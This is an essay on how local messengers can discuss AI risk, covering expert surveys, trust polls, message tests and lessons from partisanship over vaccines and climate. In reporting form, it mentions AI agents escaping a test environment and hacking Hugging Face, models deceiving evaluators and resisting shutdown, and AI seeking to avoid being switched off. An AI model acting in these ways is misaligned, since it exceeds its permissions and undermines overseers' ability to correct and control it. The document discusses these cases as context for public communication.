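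A much larger survey seems to point the other way. In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked 4,260 researchers to name the one thing about AI that worried them most (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). Only 3% named existential risk, the danger that AI will kill everyone or permanently disempower humanity. Another 4% named the problem of keeping AI under control, which the survey counted separately. Larger shares named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) or jobs (7%). However, a person's greatest worry reveals little about their other worries, so a researcher who fears fraud most may still think extinction is possible.

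Researchers' probability estimates vary widely. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent. The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to 16%. O'Donovan and colleagues object that such questions treat researchers as if they had a special ability to predict the future. They also point out that an organisation focused on existential risk ran the survey.

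More recent estimates account for how fast AI improves. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June in which AI experts estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

| Catastrophe happens by | Median expert's estimate if AI progress is slow | Median expert's estimate if AI progress is rapid |
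|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

"Rapid" means that by 2030 AI can match or beat the best humans at mental and physical tasks, and "slow" means it is still only a capable assistant. Some of the disagreement about danger may therefore come from disagreement about how fast AI will progress. The experts also thought smaller disasters were much more likely than the public did. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, compared with the public's 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from a cyberattack.

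A messenger who quotes any of these figures has to say what it measures. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that a panel of 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. The 1% in the table is far lower, but it refers to a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, and an outcome can be catastrophic with fewer deaths.

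Many people inside the industry do agree on a narrower point. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns of "a real risk" that AI will advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it. It also asks the American government to support international work on ways to control the pace. The petition can't show what share of the companies' staff agree, because it counts only the people who signed.

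*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in another survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This is an opinion about policy, which a researcher could hold out of concern about fraud or unemployment without expecting a catastrophe.

### Three views of the danger

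Some researchers think AI is likely to cause a catastrophe, or at least that the risk is too high to tolerate. Their argument starts with AI companies' plans to have AI do AI research. Each system could then help build a more capable successor, faster than people could check the work. A capable system will also have reason to avoid being switched off and to acquire resources, because both would help it achieve almost any goal. Researchers call this "instrumental convergence". No company wants to slow down alone while its rivals carry on. The *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), from the advocacy group AIPI, sets out both sides of the debate over AI rules and reports that supporters of early rules point to controlled tests in which models deceived their evaluators and resisted shutdown.

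Several people who hold this view work or have worked on the technology. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more and calls that "ridiculously high". CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reports a similar estimate from a researcher at Anthropic. The safety researcher Paul Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

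Others accept that the danger is real but expect people to manage it. Some members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel thought that smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a larger one could kill a tenth of humanity. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. In Field's survey, 35% of experts thought people could always turn off an AI that behaved badly. Such optimists do not necessarily want to rush AI development, as only 17% of Field's experts agreed that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. Pessimists reply that warnings from smaller disasters may come too late, or that competing companies may ignore them.

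A third group thinks that talk of extinction misleads people. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that a few powerful people dominate public debate with extreme promises and threats, while most researchers worry about how people will use AI. They see AI as closer to a "normal" technology, whose harms depend on who deploys it and how. On this view, stories about superintelligence distract from existing problems and leave the public feeling excluded from the conversation. O'Donovan and colleagues also advise scepticism towards anyone with money or political influence at stake. Some critics suspect companies of warning about their products to advertise how powerful those products are.

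The evidence for the third view also has limits. The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues shows what researchers care about most, but not whether the warnings are correct. It didn't test whether such warnings alienate people, and it predates two years of rapid progress. As for marketing, the staff filmed by the non-profit Palisade Research for videos described in The Jerusalem Post said that their fears were sincere, which may well be true but doesn't show that the fears are justified.

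This stems from a disagreement about what AI will become. Field found that experts' answers fell into two clusters, which treated AI either as a tool that people can control or as an agent that may escape their control. Just over half expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, while 37% expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own. The least worried experts also knew the least about AI safety research, and 63% of all the experts had either never heard of instrumental convergence or only heard of it. Field suggests that explaining these concepts better would help. That may be true, but the pattern could also arise because people who are already worried have more reason to read about them.

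Experts disagree about the economics too. The CFR, an American foreign policy institute, asked 350 experts whether a few organisations would still control the most advanced AI in 2035. They split almost evenly, 46% to 54%. The institute thinks they split because some expect progress to keep requiring huge amounts of computing power and others expect breakthroughs to make it cheap.

A messenger who says only that "experts disagree" is therefore giving a poor summary. It would be more useful to say that they disagree about whether AI will have goals of its own, how fast it will improve, and whether people will get a warning they can act on. Listeners can then follow the news with those questions in mind.

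### Whom people trust on AI

Americans trust AI scientists less than other scientists. ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts* describes surveys the Annenberg Public Policy Center ran between 2023 and 2025. On a five-point scale, AI scientists scored 2.97 for trustworthiness, against 3.62 for climate scientists and about 3.6 for scientists in general. They scored even lower on sharing the respondent's values (2.67) and on whether their work avoided unintended consequences (2.33 in 2025). These scores hardly changed between 2024 and 2025, although more people were using AI.

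This distrust was not mainly political. Ideology explained 2–7% of the variation in how people saw AI scientists, compared with 31% for climate scientists. These surveys were all done before the alarms of 2026, so party loyalty may matter more now.

Many people also distrust AI companies. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of about 10,000 people in the United States and four European countries. It found that 42% thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they did.

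Newer polls show that Americans are already worried about AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October 2026 poll in which 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control, but few thought either party would handle AI better. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a September poll taken shortly after warnings by industry figures. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

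A messenger who sets out to warn her neighbours about AI may therefore find that they are already worried and would rather have the risks explained. The polls measure worry and approval, so they can't show whether people would believe a librarian's explanation. The messenger also has to get her information from the scientists and companies that people distrust, and some of that distrust may pass to her, especially if everything on her reading list comes from one side of the debate.

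### The Hugging Face incident and the dial tests

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves instead of only answering questions, when the agents broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its work on advanced models as a result. OpenAI's chief scientist wrote that no lab had solved AI alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer.

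The incident happened to become part of a message test. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants turned a dial up or down as they listened to a script, so researchers could see which sentences they liked. In the first round, on 28 and 29 July, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

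The second round took place on 13 and 20 August, after the full story of the Hugging Face incident had come out. This time, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a plain account of what the agents had done. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the account had "a sizable persuasive effect" and that warnings about future dangers no longer seemed like scaremongering.

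The model of belief change could explain the difference if more of the liberals thought the executives were speaking against their own interest, while more of the conservatives thought they were boasting about their products' power or hoping for rules that would burden smaller competitors. Engagious did not test this explanation. An account of an actual event depends much less on what the listener thinks of Sam Altman.

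Because these were focus groups, the results are a reason to try the account elsewhere, but they don't measure how well it works. Engagious doesn't say how many people took part. It also changed the script in other ways between the rounds, replacing a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising, and acknowledging that the danger sounded like something from Hollywood. Any of these changes could have helped, as could two more weeks of news about AI. People in a focus group may also influence one another. The groups didn't test messengers, because the script named the executives but they did not deliver it. Nobody knows whether the participants were still worried after that evening.

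Support for safety rules depended less on the script. Even in the first round, both participants who feared a catastrophe and those who didn't favoured all six proposed policies, such as requiring companies to report dangerous incidents. Conservatives preferred specific measures to "more regulation", and some liberals doubted that the government would enforce any rules competently. A rival script promising great benefits from AI did badly, though a better-written one might have done better.

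A vivid story can also persuade people too much. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that companies will one day lose control of their AI with disastrous results. She might judge that an incident like this one would be 90% likely by now if companies were going to lose control, and 60% likely if they were not, since engineers often find and fix faults in new technology. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, so her belief should rise to about 27%. If she is so horrified that it rises to 70%, she has changed her mind more than the evidence warrants. A messenger can guard against this by describing what happened and then saying that researchers draw different lessons from it.

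### Jobs, children and extinction

Trippenbach and colleagues tested a wider range of messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each participant answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. The researchers wanted to find out which messages would get people to act, for example by signing a petition.

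Jobs ranked first overall, children second and existential risk last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, but it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. The three messages about children did about equally well, so the theme seemed to matter more than the wording. By contrast, most of the poor result for mental health came from one badly received message about an AI therapist.

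Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations. People avoid thinking about death, they underestimate how quickly anything that keeps doubling will grow, and they engage more easily with dangers that affect their own lives. All three are plausible, but the experiment didn't test them.

The ranking shows that most people found other messages more compelling than those about extinction when they saw them side by side. It doesn't show that messages about extinction fail, because in a forced choice some theme has to come last even if people find every message persuasive. The test also didn't measure whether people would act on a message, for example by signing a petition. In separate focus groups, people who worried about their jobs seldom connected the worry with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The survey also took place nine months before the Hugging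 Face incident, which may have made loss of control seem less abstract.

### An evening at Harvard

Kestin and Soares studied what happens when people hear the argument about extinction at length. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes at a public event at Harvard University. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as the possibility that models trained on human writing will understand human values. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

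About 180 people attended the event, and 89 of them completed the same anonymous survey before and after it. The survey asked how likely AI was to cause extinction or a similar permanent loss of human power if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 kept them the same. Newcomers changed most, with nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raising their estimates and none lowering them. Among ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

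The event probably changed some answers, since they shifted within about an hour. But the participants had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and their initial estimate was ten times the 2023 median among AI researchers. A random group of neighbours might react quite differently. The study had no comparison group or later follow-up, and the speaker helped write it. Participants may also have felt they ought to be more worried after such a talk, even though the form was anonymous.

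It is also unclear whether the change was an improvement. Newcomers' confidence rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, more than anyone else's, after one evening with one speaker. The average answer moved further from what researchers said in 2023, although the researchers were not asked to assume that companies would carry on unimpeded. The network exists to inform people, so a better test would be whether attendees could explain why Soares expects disaster and why other experts don't, regardless of how their own estimates changed.

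### Should a messenger start with present harms?

Trippenbach and colleagues recommend leading with jobs and children because people respond to these subjects. O'Donovan and colleagues would favour present harms because researchers and the public already agree about many of them. Given a list of AI's possible negative effects, both researchers and the public most often chose disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. A messenger who starts with present harms is also talking about things her listeners can check, since they may know someone who has lost work to AI or received a call in a cloned voice.

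The objection is that this can be evasive. Engagious planned its script to start with people's current concerns, then "harness that credibility to introduce catastrophic risks". Political campaigns often do this, but a neighbour has more to lose. If she talks about chatbots and homework for half an hour because she wants people to worry about extinction, some of them will notice and may reasonably wonder what else she has planned without telling them. Geoffrey Irving, a researcher who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, told Reuters that it was up to him and the rest of the field "to be direct".

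A further, practical objection is that people who come to care about AI through jobs may support retraining schemes, which would do nothing to keep a powerful system under control. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that everyday concerns will make AI a bigger political issue and create demand for wider safeguards. That might happen, but their test measured only which messages people chose. A parent who wants to protect her son from a harmful chatbot also may not want anyone to use that worry to recruit her to a different cause.

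The order of subjects matters less than whether the messenger is open about it. She can say at the start, "I'm going to talk about scams, then jobs, and then about why some researchers think AI could end very badly. You may care about only one of these." She should discuss each subject for its own sake and give separate evidence for it, since fraud losses are not evidence that extinction is more likely. She can check her approach by asking whether she would be comfortable if a listener read her notes.

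### A sermon and a discussion

Religious leaders show both what trusted messengers can add and the limits of their authority. Pope Leo XIV told the cardinals in May 2025 that he had chosen his name partly because Leo XIII had responded to the first industrial revolution, and that AI now posed new challenges to human dignity, justice and labour. He has since addressed AI in an encyclical, or formal papal teaching letter, called *Magnifica Humanitas*. In an open letter to President Trump, also in May 2025, the American evangelical ministers Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez welcomed AI tools for curing disease but opposed machines smarter than people that nobody knows how to control.

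It is hard to tell whether such statements have changed many minds. In 2026 Americans also heard about the Hugging Face incident, calls by AI executives for a slowdown, and a midterm campaign in which data centres were an issue. If a poll found Catholics more worried at the end of the year than at the beginning, any of these could be the reason. Newspaper coverage of an encyclical doesn't show that parishioners have read it, and hearing a sermon about it may not change a parishioner's mind. A diocese could learn more by randomly choosing some parishes to discuss the encyclical two months before the others, and comparing the two groups' answers to a short survey in between.

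A priest can speak with authority on some moral questions about AI, such as what people owe to a neighbour who loses her job, whether a lonely child should confide in a machine, and who should answer for the harm a machine does. His congregation comes partly to hear about such questions. But he has no special knowledge of whether AI will develop its own goals. If he says from the pulpit that it will, some people will believe him because he is a priest, and others will trust his judgment less on everything else.

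Suppose Father Michael wants to preach about AI. Nobody can interrupt a sermon, so he could keep it to the moral questions and invite people to stay afterwards to discuss the disputed facts. He might give ten minutes each to a parishioner who works in software and thinks the fears are overblown, and to a lecturer from the local university who is frightened of AI. The Harvard event had a moderator who raised objections, but a second speaker who believes the objections would probably argue them better.

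Somebody will ask whether we are all going to die. Father Michael could answer: "I don't know. Some of the people who build these systems think there's at least a one in ten chance of it. Others think that is far too high, and some think it's the wrong thing to worry about." He can add what his faith says about living with uncertainty, as long as he makes clear that the researchers didn't say it. If a teenager asks and seems to mean it, he should talk to her afterwards and ask how she is sleeping.

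### A short message a neighbour could use

The following message takes less than two minutes to read aloud. It separates what has happened from what experts dispute, and ends with things people can do regardless of which experts are right.

> "In July 2026, AI systems that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into another company's computers. OpenAI paused some of its work afterwards. Criminals are also using AI to copy people's voices and ask their families for money. Experts disagree about where this is heading. Some think AI could escape human control and kill a great many people, perhaps everyone. Others think the danger is real but that we'll see problems coming and deal with them. Others think talk of extinction distracts us from fraud, false information and lost jobs. In one survey this year, the typical expert put the chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity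 by 2100 at about 2% if AI improves slowly and 10% if it improves quickly. Nobody knows who is right, and you don't have to decide today. You can agree on a family word for calls that ask for money. You can ask your employer or your child's school what they use AI for and who checks it. If you have a view on what the government should do, whether that's more rules or fewer, you can tell your representative. Nobody is paying me to say this. I'll be in the library on Thursday at six with articles by people who disagree with one another."

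The last sentence has to be true, and a paid messenger should say who pays her. She can give her own opinion if asked, as long as she calls it an opinion. The figures will go out of date, so the printed copy needs a date, and somebody needs to be responsible for checking the message every few months.

Describing three views side by side can make a small group look as large as a big one, just as equal airtime for sceptical Czech doctors can. Nobody has counted how many AI experts hold each of the views in this message, so listeners should not assume that a third of experts hold each one. Where a count exists, the messenger should use it, for example by saying that about three-quarters of the experts in one small survey thought AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

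Before using the message, she should show it to at least one person who holds each view and ask whether it describes their view fairly. She should then read it to three or four neighbours and ask them to explain it back to her. If one says "the experts think we're doomed" and another says "the experts think it's fine", she needs to rewrite the second paragraph.

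## Keeping the network from becoming partisan

A librarian can describe every view of AI risk fairly and still lose half her audience if they think she is speaking for the other party. Many people expect their political opponents to say whatever suits their party, whether or not it is true, so they treat an opponent's statement as weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. A network therefore has to watch whether its subject or its messengers are becoming partisan.

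### How a subject becomes partisan

The coronavirus pandemic shows how fast an issue can become partisan. In March 2020, 89% of Democrats and 84% of Republicans approved of cancelling large gatherings, according to Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Endorsements vs. information*. By that autumn, only about half of Republicans still supported travel restrictions, while support among Democrats remained higher. A year later, the vaccination rate was 91% among Democrats and 62% among Republicans.

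Meanwhile, the parties' leaders had taken different positions. Many people take their opinions on unfamiliar subjects from politicians they already support, and once enough of them do so, the opinion signals which party someone supports. People then guess how a stranger votes from whether they wear a mask, and a nurse who recommends masks seems to be endorsing a party.

Even hurricane warnings can become partisan. On 5 September 2017, five days before Hurricane Irma reached Florida, the conservative radio host Rush Limbaugh told his listeners that people were using hurricanes to create panic and promote a climate change agenda. In *Political storms*, Long, Chen and Rohla (2020) used location data from 2.7 million smartphones in Florida and Texas to find out who left home before hurricanes. They estimated each owner's vote using the 2016 presidential result in the precinct where the phone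 was usually located at night.

Before Hurricane Irma, 34% of likely Trump voters in Florida evacuated, compared with 45% of likely Clinton voters, a gap that had not appeared in earlier hurricanes. It remained when the researchers compared people who lived within 150 metres of each other and so faced much the same danger. UCLA Anderson Review's *Amid Unfounded ‘Hurricane Skepticism,’ Trump Voters Were Less Likely to Evacuate* adds that the two groups had left at about the same rate in the two days before Limbaugh's broadcast. The gap was widest on 6 and 7 September, when Google searches for Limbaugh and the hurricane peaked.

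The comparison between neighbours makes politics a likely explanation, but it is less certain how much of the gap was due to Limbaugh. The researchers didn't know who had heard him, and mainstream news outlets had spread his remarks well beyond his audience. A gap would also have been harder to see in the first days if few people were leaving yet. Two days after the broadcast, Limbaugh hinted on air that he was evacuating too.

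No local network could have stopped the broadcast, but a neighbour known to like Limbaugh might have persuaded some of his listeners by packing her car.

### What a messenger loses by taking sides

A messenger can become partisan even if her subject does not. In October 2020 the scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president, arguing that Donald Trump had mishandled the pandemic. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023) tested how the endorsement affected the journal's credibility. Zhang surveyed 4,260 Americans in the summer of 2021. A randomly chosen half read about the endorsement, and the other half read about the journal's new visual design.

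Reading about the endorsement lowered Trump supporters' trust that *Nature* was well informed (by 0.85 standard deviations) and unbiased (by 0.63). Both are very large effects for a short message. Zhang then offered all participants articles, from a choice of sources, on how well vaccines worked against new variants of the virus. Among Trump supporters, 23% of those who had read about the endorsement asked for the *Nature* article, compared with 37% of those who had read about the design. The endorsement also lowered Trump supporters' trust in American scientists in general, though by much less.

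Biden supporters trusted *Nature* only slightly more after reading about the endorsement, and neither side changed its mind about the candidates. Under the model, trust changed more among Trump supporters because many of them had not expected the endorsement, whereas Biden supporters already trusted the journal and learned little new about it. Consistent with this, trust fell two to three times as much among Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely as among those who had been sure there was one.

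The experiment shows how people react when they are told of an endorsement, but many *Nature* sceptics would never otherwise have heard of it. Zhang asked his questions straight away, so the distrust may have faded later. Still, a second experiment, which its researchers describe in The Conversation, also found that journals' endorsements of Biden lowered trust in science, most of all among conservatives. A pastor or barber who endorses a candidate takes a greater risk than *Nature* does, because his neighbours will hear about it.

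### Pope Francis and climate change

Trusted authorities also struggle when a subject is already partisan. In June 2015 Pope Francis published *Laudato si’*, an encyclical that called action on climate change a moral duty. Some environmental campaigners hoped it would persuade conservative Catholics, who trusted the Church but tended to doubt the science. Before its release, 62% of Catholic Democrats believed people were causing climate change, compared with 24% of Catholic Republicans.

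For *Cross-pressuring conservative Catholics?*, Li, Hilgard and colleagues (2016) interviewed 2,755 Americans by telephone, about half of them shortly before the encyclical came out and half shortly after. Liberals who had heard of it were more concerned about climate change than liberals who hadn't, while conservatives who had heard of it were less concerned than those who hadn't. Conservative Catholics who had heard of the encyclical also rated the pope as less credible on climate change than those who hadn't, so they seem to have resolved the conflict between their church and their party by trusting the pope less on the issue.

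The effects were small, and people with strong views on climate change may simply have been more likely to notice the encyclical. To check, the researchers looked at 602 people interviewed both before and after its release. Opinions on climate change had barely moved, and the 175 people who learned of the encyclical between the interviews did not become significantly more polarised. Conservatives again tended to rate the pope's credibility lower. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Pope’s Encyclical Boosted His Credibility on Climate Change, Especially Among Liberals* summarises a separate analysis of the same panel, which also found no direct effect on beliefs about how serious climate change is.

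Landrum's (2022) review of this research is slightly more hopeful. Conservatives were less receptive, but surveys of the whole population found small and perhaps temporary rises in concern after the encyclical. Popes may also have more influence over longer periods. American Catholics supported the death penalty more than other Americans did in the 1970s, but less by 2004, nine years after an encyclical by John Paul II discouraged it, according to Good Authority. Much else changed in those decades, so the encyclical may have had little to do with the shift.

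These studies mostly tested the influence of a distant pope whom people heard about through the news, and Republican politicians had begun to criticise his message before he published it. They provide little evidence about the influence of parish priests. In a survey that July, 40% of American Catholics had heard of the encyclical, and only 23% of those, or about one Catholic in eleven, had heard about it at Mass. Anyone who expects Pope Leo's encyclical on AI to reach both parties should probably first find out how many priests intend to discuss it.

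### When a co-partisan can help

Party loyalty can also help, because a messenger who supports the audience's own party may persuade people who dismiss everyone else. In *Elite party cues increase vaccination intentions among Republicans*, Sophia Pink and colleagues (2021) showed endorsements of the COVID-19 vaccine by either Republican or Democratic politicians to unvaccinated Republicans. Those who saw Republican politicians reported vaccination intentions about 7% higher than those who saw Democrats, and about 6% higher than a group that saw neither. In *Effects of political versus expert messaging on vaccination intentions of Trump voters*, Robertson, Bentele and colleagues (2021) found that a short video of Trump endorsing the vaccine also raised intentions among 387 unvaccinated Trump voters.

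People who intend to get vaccinated often don't, so a field trial by Larsen, Ryan and colleagues (2023), reported in *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues*, is more useful than evidence about intentions. They made a 27-second advert from Fox News interviews in which Trump recommended the vaccine. In October 2021 they paid just under $100,000 to show it on YouTube in 1,014 randomly chosen counties where vaccination lagged. The advert reached about 6 million people.

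The researchers estimate that the adverts produced 103 extra vaccinations in the average county, or about 104,000 in total, at a cost of roughly a dollar each. The estimate is very uncertain. By the usual 95% standard, the data are compatible with anything from no benefit to about 250 extra vaccinations per county. The result was weaker still when the researchers measured vaccination as a share of the population and gave larger counties more weight. The effect also seemed larger in counties where Trump's support was below about 69% than in those where it was higher, which is surprising if the adverts worked through loyalty to him.

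Even so, Larsen and colleagues' best estimate from the trial is a rise of 0.57 percentage points in a county's vaccination rate, whereas the doctors' Facebook videos can have added at most about 0.13. The two campaigns also differed in platform, timing and content, so this is only weak evidence that Trump was more effective than the doctors.

The same messenger can backfire with a mixed audience. Baxter-King and colleagues ran ten experiments with 85,191 responses between 2020 and 2022. In October 2020 they asked people how likely they were to take a free, safe and effective vaccine, and told some of them that Trump had endorsed it. His endorsement raised intentions among strong Republicans but lowered them among Democrats, and average intentions fell by 9 points. The YouTube adverts avoided much of this problem because they ran most often on Fox News's channel, to disproportionately Republican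 viewers.

Co-partisans don't always persuade their own side. In spring 2021, endorsements by Biden and Barack Obama each lowered intentions to get vaccinated by about 10 points among people who were still unvaccinated, including Democrats. Baxter-King and colleagues, who had not expected this, suggest that Democrats who had refused the vaccine for that long may have had weak ties to their party, or may have wondered why the vaccine needed so much endorsing. *Can targeted messages reduce COVID-19 vaccination hesitancy?*, a trial from the same spring, found mixed evidence that Trump was especially persuasive to conservatives. By then, the people most willing to listen had presumably already been vaccinated.

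### How partisan AI is now

Republicans and Democrats are about equally worried about AI. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and found almost no party difference in how risky people thought AI was for society. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports the same for everyday uses, but found that the parties differed on regulation.

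Polls reported by the Cobb County Courier (*Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*), Fox News and the Star-Telegram (*How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*) fit this pattern. The Star-Telegram's poll comes from AIPI, which campaigns on AI safety.

| View | Democrats | Republicans | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is very or extremely risky for society | 49% | 47% | Eom and colleagues |
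| AI will threaten the future of humanity | 60% | 53% | Cobb County Courier |
| Rules should put protecting the public before innovation | 83% | 77% | Fox News |
| The government should review the most advanced models before release | 76% | 64% | Star-Telegram |
| The federal government should fund AI research | 54% | 45% | Eom and colleagues |

The polls used different samples and wording, so small differences between the gaps mean little. But every gap is far smaller than the 29 points that separated the parties on vaccination in 2021, or the 38 points between Catholic Democrats and Catholic Republicans on the cause of climate change. The parties also seem to differ more on what the government should do about AI than on whether it is dangerous. Even on policy, most Republicans and most Democrats often agree. For example, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans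 Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, majorities in both parties think the government has done too little to regulate AI.

Republicans' and Democrats' opinions of the companies are moving apart faster. Axios (2026) reports that in a yearly poll of corporate reputations, OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The gap is also widening for Nvidia, Meta and other companies that depend on AI. A messenger who criticises OpenAI may therefore start to sound like a Democrat, even if she is only describing what its agents did to Hugging Face.

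Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, investigated why AI has not become as partisan as vaccines. They ran an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Participants saw either no statement or one of three versions of an invented politician's statement about AI and automation. One version promised new jobs and higher productivity, another warned of job losses and worse working conditions, and the third combined the two.

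The pessimistic statement raised the share of people who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. But none of the statements made people more willing to sign one of three petitions on Change.org. Without a statement, 45% of participants were willing to sign. The optimistic and balanced statements each lowered this by about 3 points, and the pessimistic one had no clear effect. People tended to move away from their earlier opinions instead of hardening them, and in a follow-up about two months later the researchers found no remaining effect on policy preferences.

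Battiston and colleagues conclude that parties have had little to gain by fighting over AI. That is a reasonable explanation for 2024 but weak assurance about the future. The invented politician had no party, so the experiment tested arguments about AI without the party labels that made hurricanes and vaccines partisan. If Trump had read out one version and Biden another, the results might have been very different. The drop in petition-signing should worry campaigners more than a network, whose job is to inform people whether or not they sign anything.

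The campaign of autumn 2026 was a harder test, since AI adverts and data centres both featured in it. In that October's poll on the pace of AI, few people thought that either party would handle AI better, so neither party seems to have made the issue its own by then. None of these polls included the same questions before and after the campaign, though, so the election's effect is unknown. A network could ask people in its own town every six months how worried they are about AI and which party they would trust to deal with it. If the answers begin to split by party, the network will need to change how it presents the subject.

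### Choosing rules for a local network

**Pairing messengers from opposing parties.** In a small town, everybody knows how the pastor votes, so a network can't make each messenger neutral. It can, however, recruit supporters of both parties and have two of them speak together. Suppose listeners give a messenger from their own party a likelihood ratio of 3 and one from the other party a ratio of 0.5, because they think an opponent is twice as likely to make a claim if it is false than if it is true. A single messenger would raise belief from 20% to 43% on her own side and lower it to 11% on the other. If two messengers from opposing parties have each checked the claim independently, the combined ratio is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, and belief rises to 27% on both sides. The average is about the same, but neither side believes the claim less than before. A real pair may do better, since listeners have less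 reason to suspect a political motive when opponents agree.

The closest evidence comes from Baxter-King and colleagues' first experiment. When Trump and Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, endorsed the vaccine together, Trump's negative and polarising effects disappeared. But Fauci alone had raised intentions to get vaccinated by 5.5 points without dividing the parties, so the pair did worse than he did by himself. The experiment also didn't test a Republican and a Democrat speaking together. Introducing two speakers by party could make a neutral subject seem political. For a talk on voice cloning, the network should send someone people trust. It can keep the Republican-Democrat pair for subjects that already divide the town, such as AI regulation.

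One alternative is to send each party its own messenger, and the YouTube adverts are an argument for it. The danger is that the two messengers will start saying different things and somebody will record them both. They should use the same facts, and each should be willing to give the talk to the other's audience.

**Separating facts from policy advice.** Factual messages did not divide people as Trump's endorsement did. In late 2022, Baxter-King and colleagues told some Americans about an expected winter surge in infections and the protection that boosters gave. This raised intentions to get a booster by more than 8 points, with similar increases in both parties. Some of their other factual messages had little effect on anyone. None of the five information experiments showed a clear partisan split, though two had samples too small to rule out a 10-point difference between the parties. Americans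 agree more about AI's dangers than about what the government should do, so a messenger who discusses only the dangers starts from wider agreement.

There are good arguments against strictly separating facts from policy advice. People who learn about a danger naturally ask what to do about it, and a messenger who refuses to discuss laws may seem evasive. Choosing which facts to present can also be political. And giving advice doesn't always damage a messenger's credibility. Zhang cites an experiment in which climate scientists who argued for particular policies lost little or no credibility, but thinks endorsing a candidate is riskier because it goes further than supporting a policy. In experiments by Baxter-King and colleagues, official advice on masks had similar effects on supporters of both parties.

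A workable rule would let messengers freely give practical advice, such as agreeing on a family code word. They could also explain the main proposed laws and the best arguments for and against each, but give a personal opinion only if asked. They would never endorse a candidate while representing the network. A messenger who wants to campaign could step back until after the election, because neighbours may associate her campaigning with the network even if she keeps the two roles separate.

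**Silence near elections.** Some networks may prefer to stop all work in the last few weeks of a campaign, because almost anything a messenger says about AI then could help one candidate. A talk on regulation can usually wait until after the election. But fakes about candidates do the most damage in those weeks, when there is the least time to answer them, and a dishonest campaign that knows when the network will go quiet can release a fake just after that date.

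Pausing only some of the work makes more sense. The network could cancel talks on AI policy for the last month but keep helping fraud victims and correcting fakes. It should publish the dates at least a year ahead, before anybody knows whom the pause will help. None of the experiments here tested such a pause, so the case for it rests on judgment.

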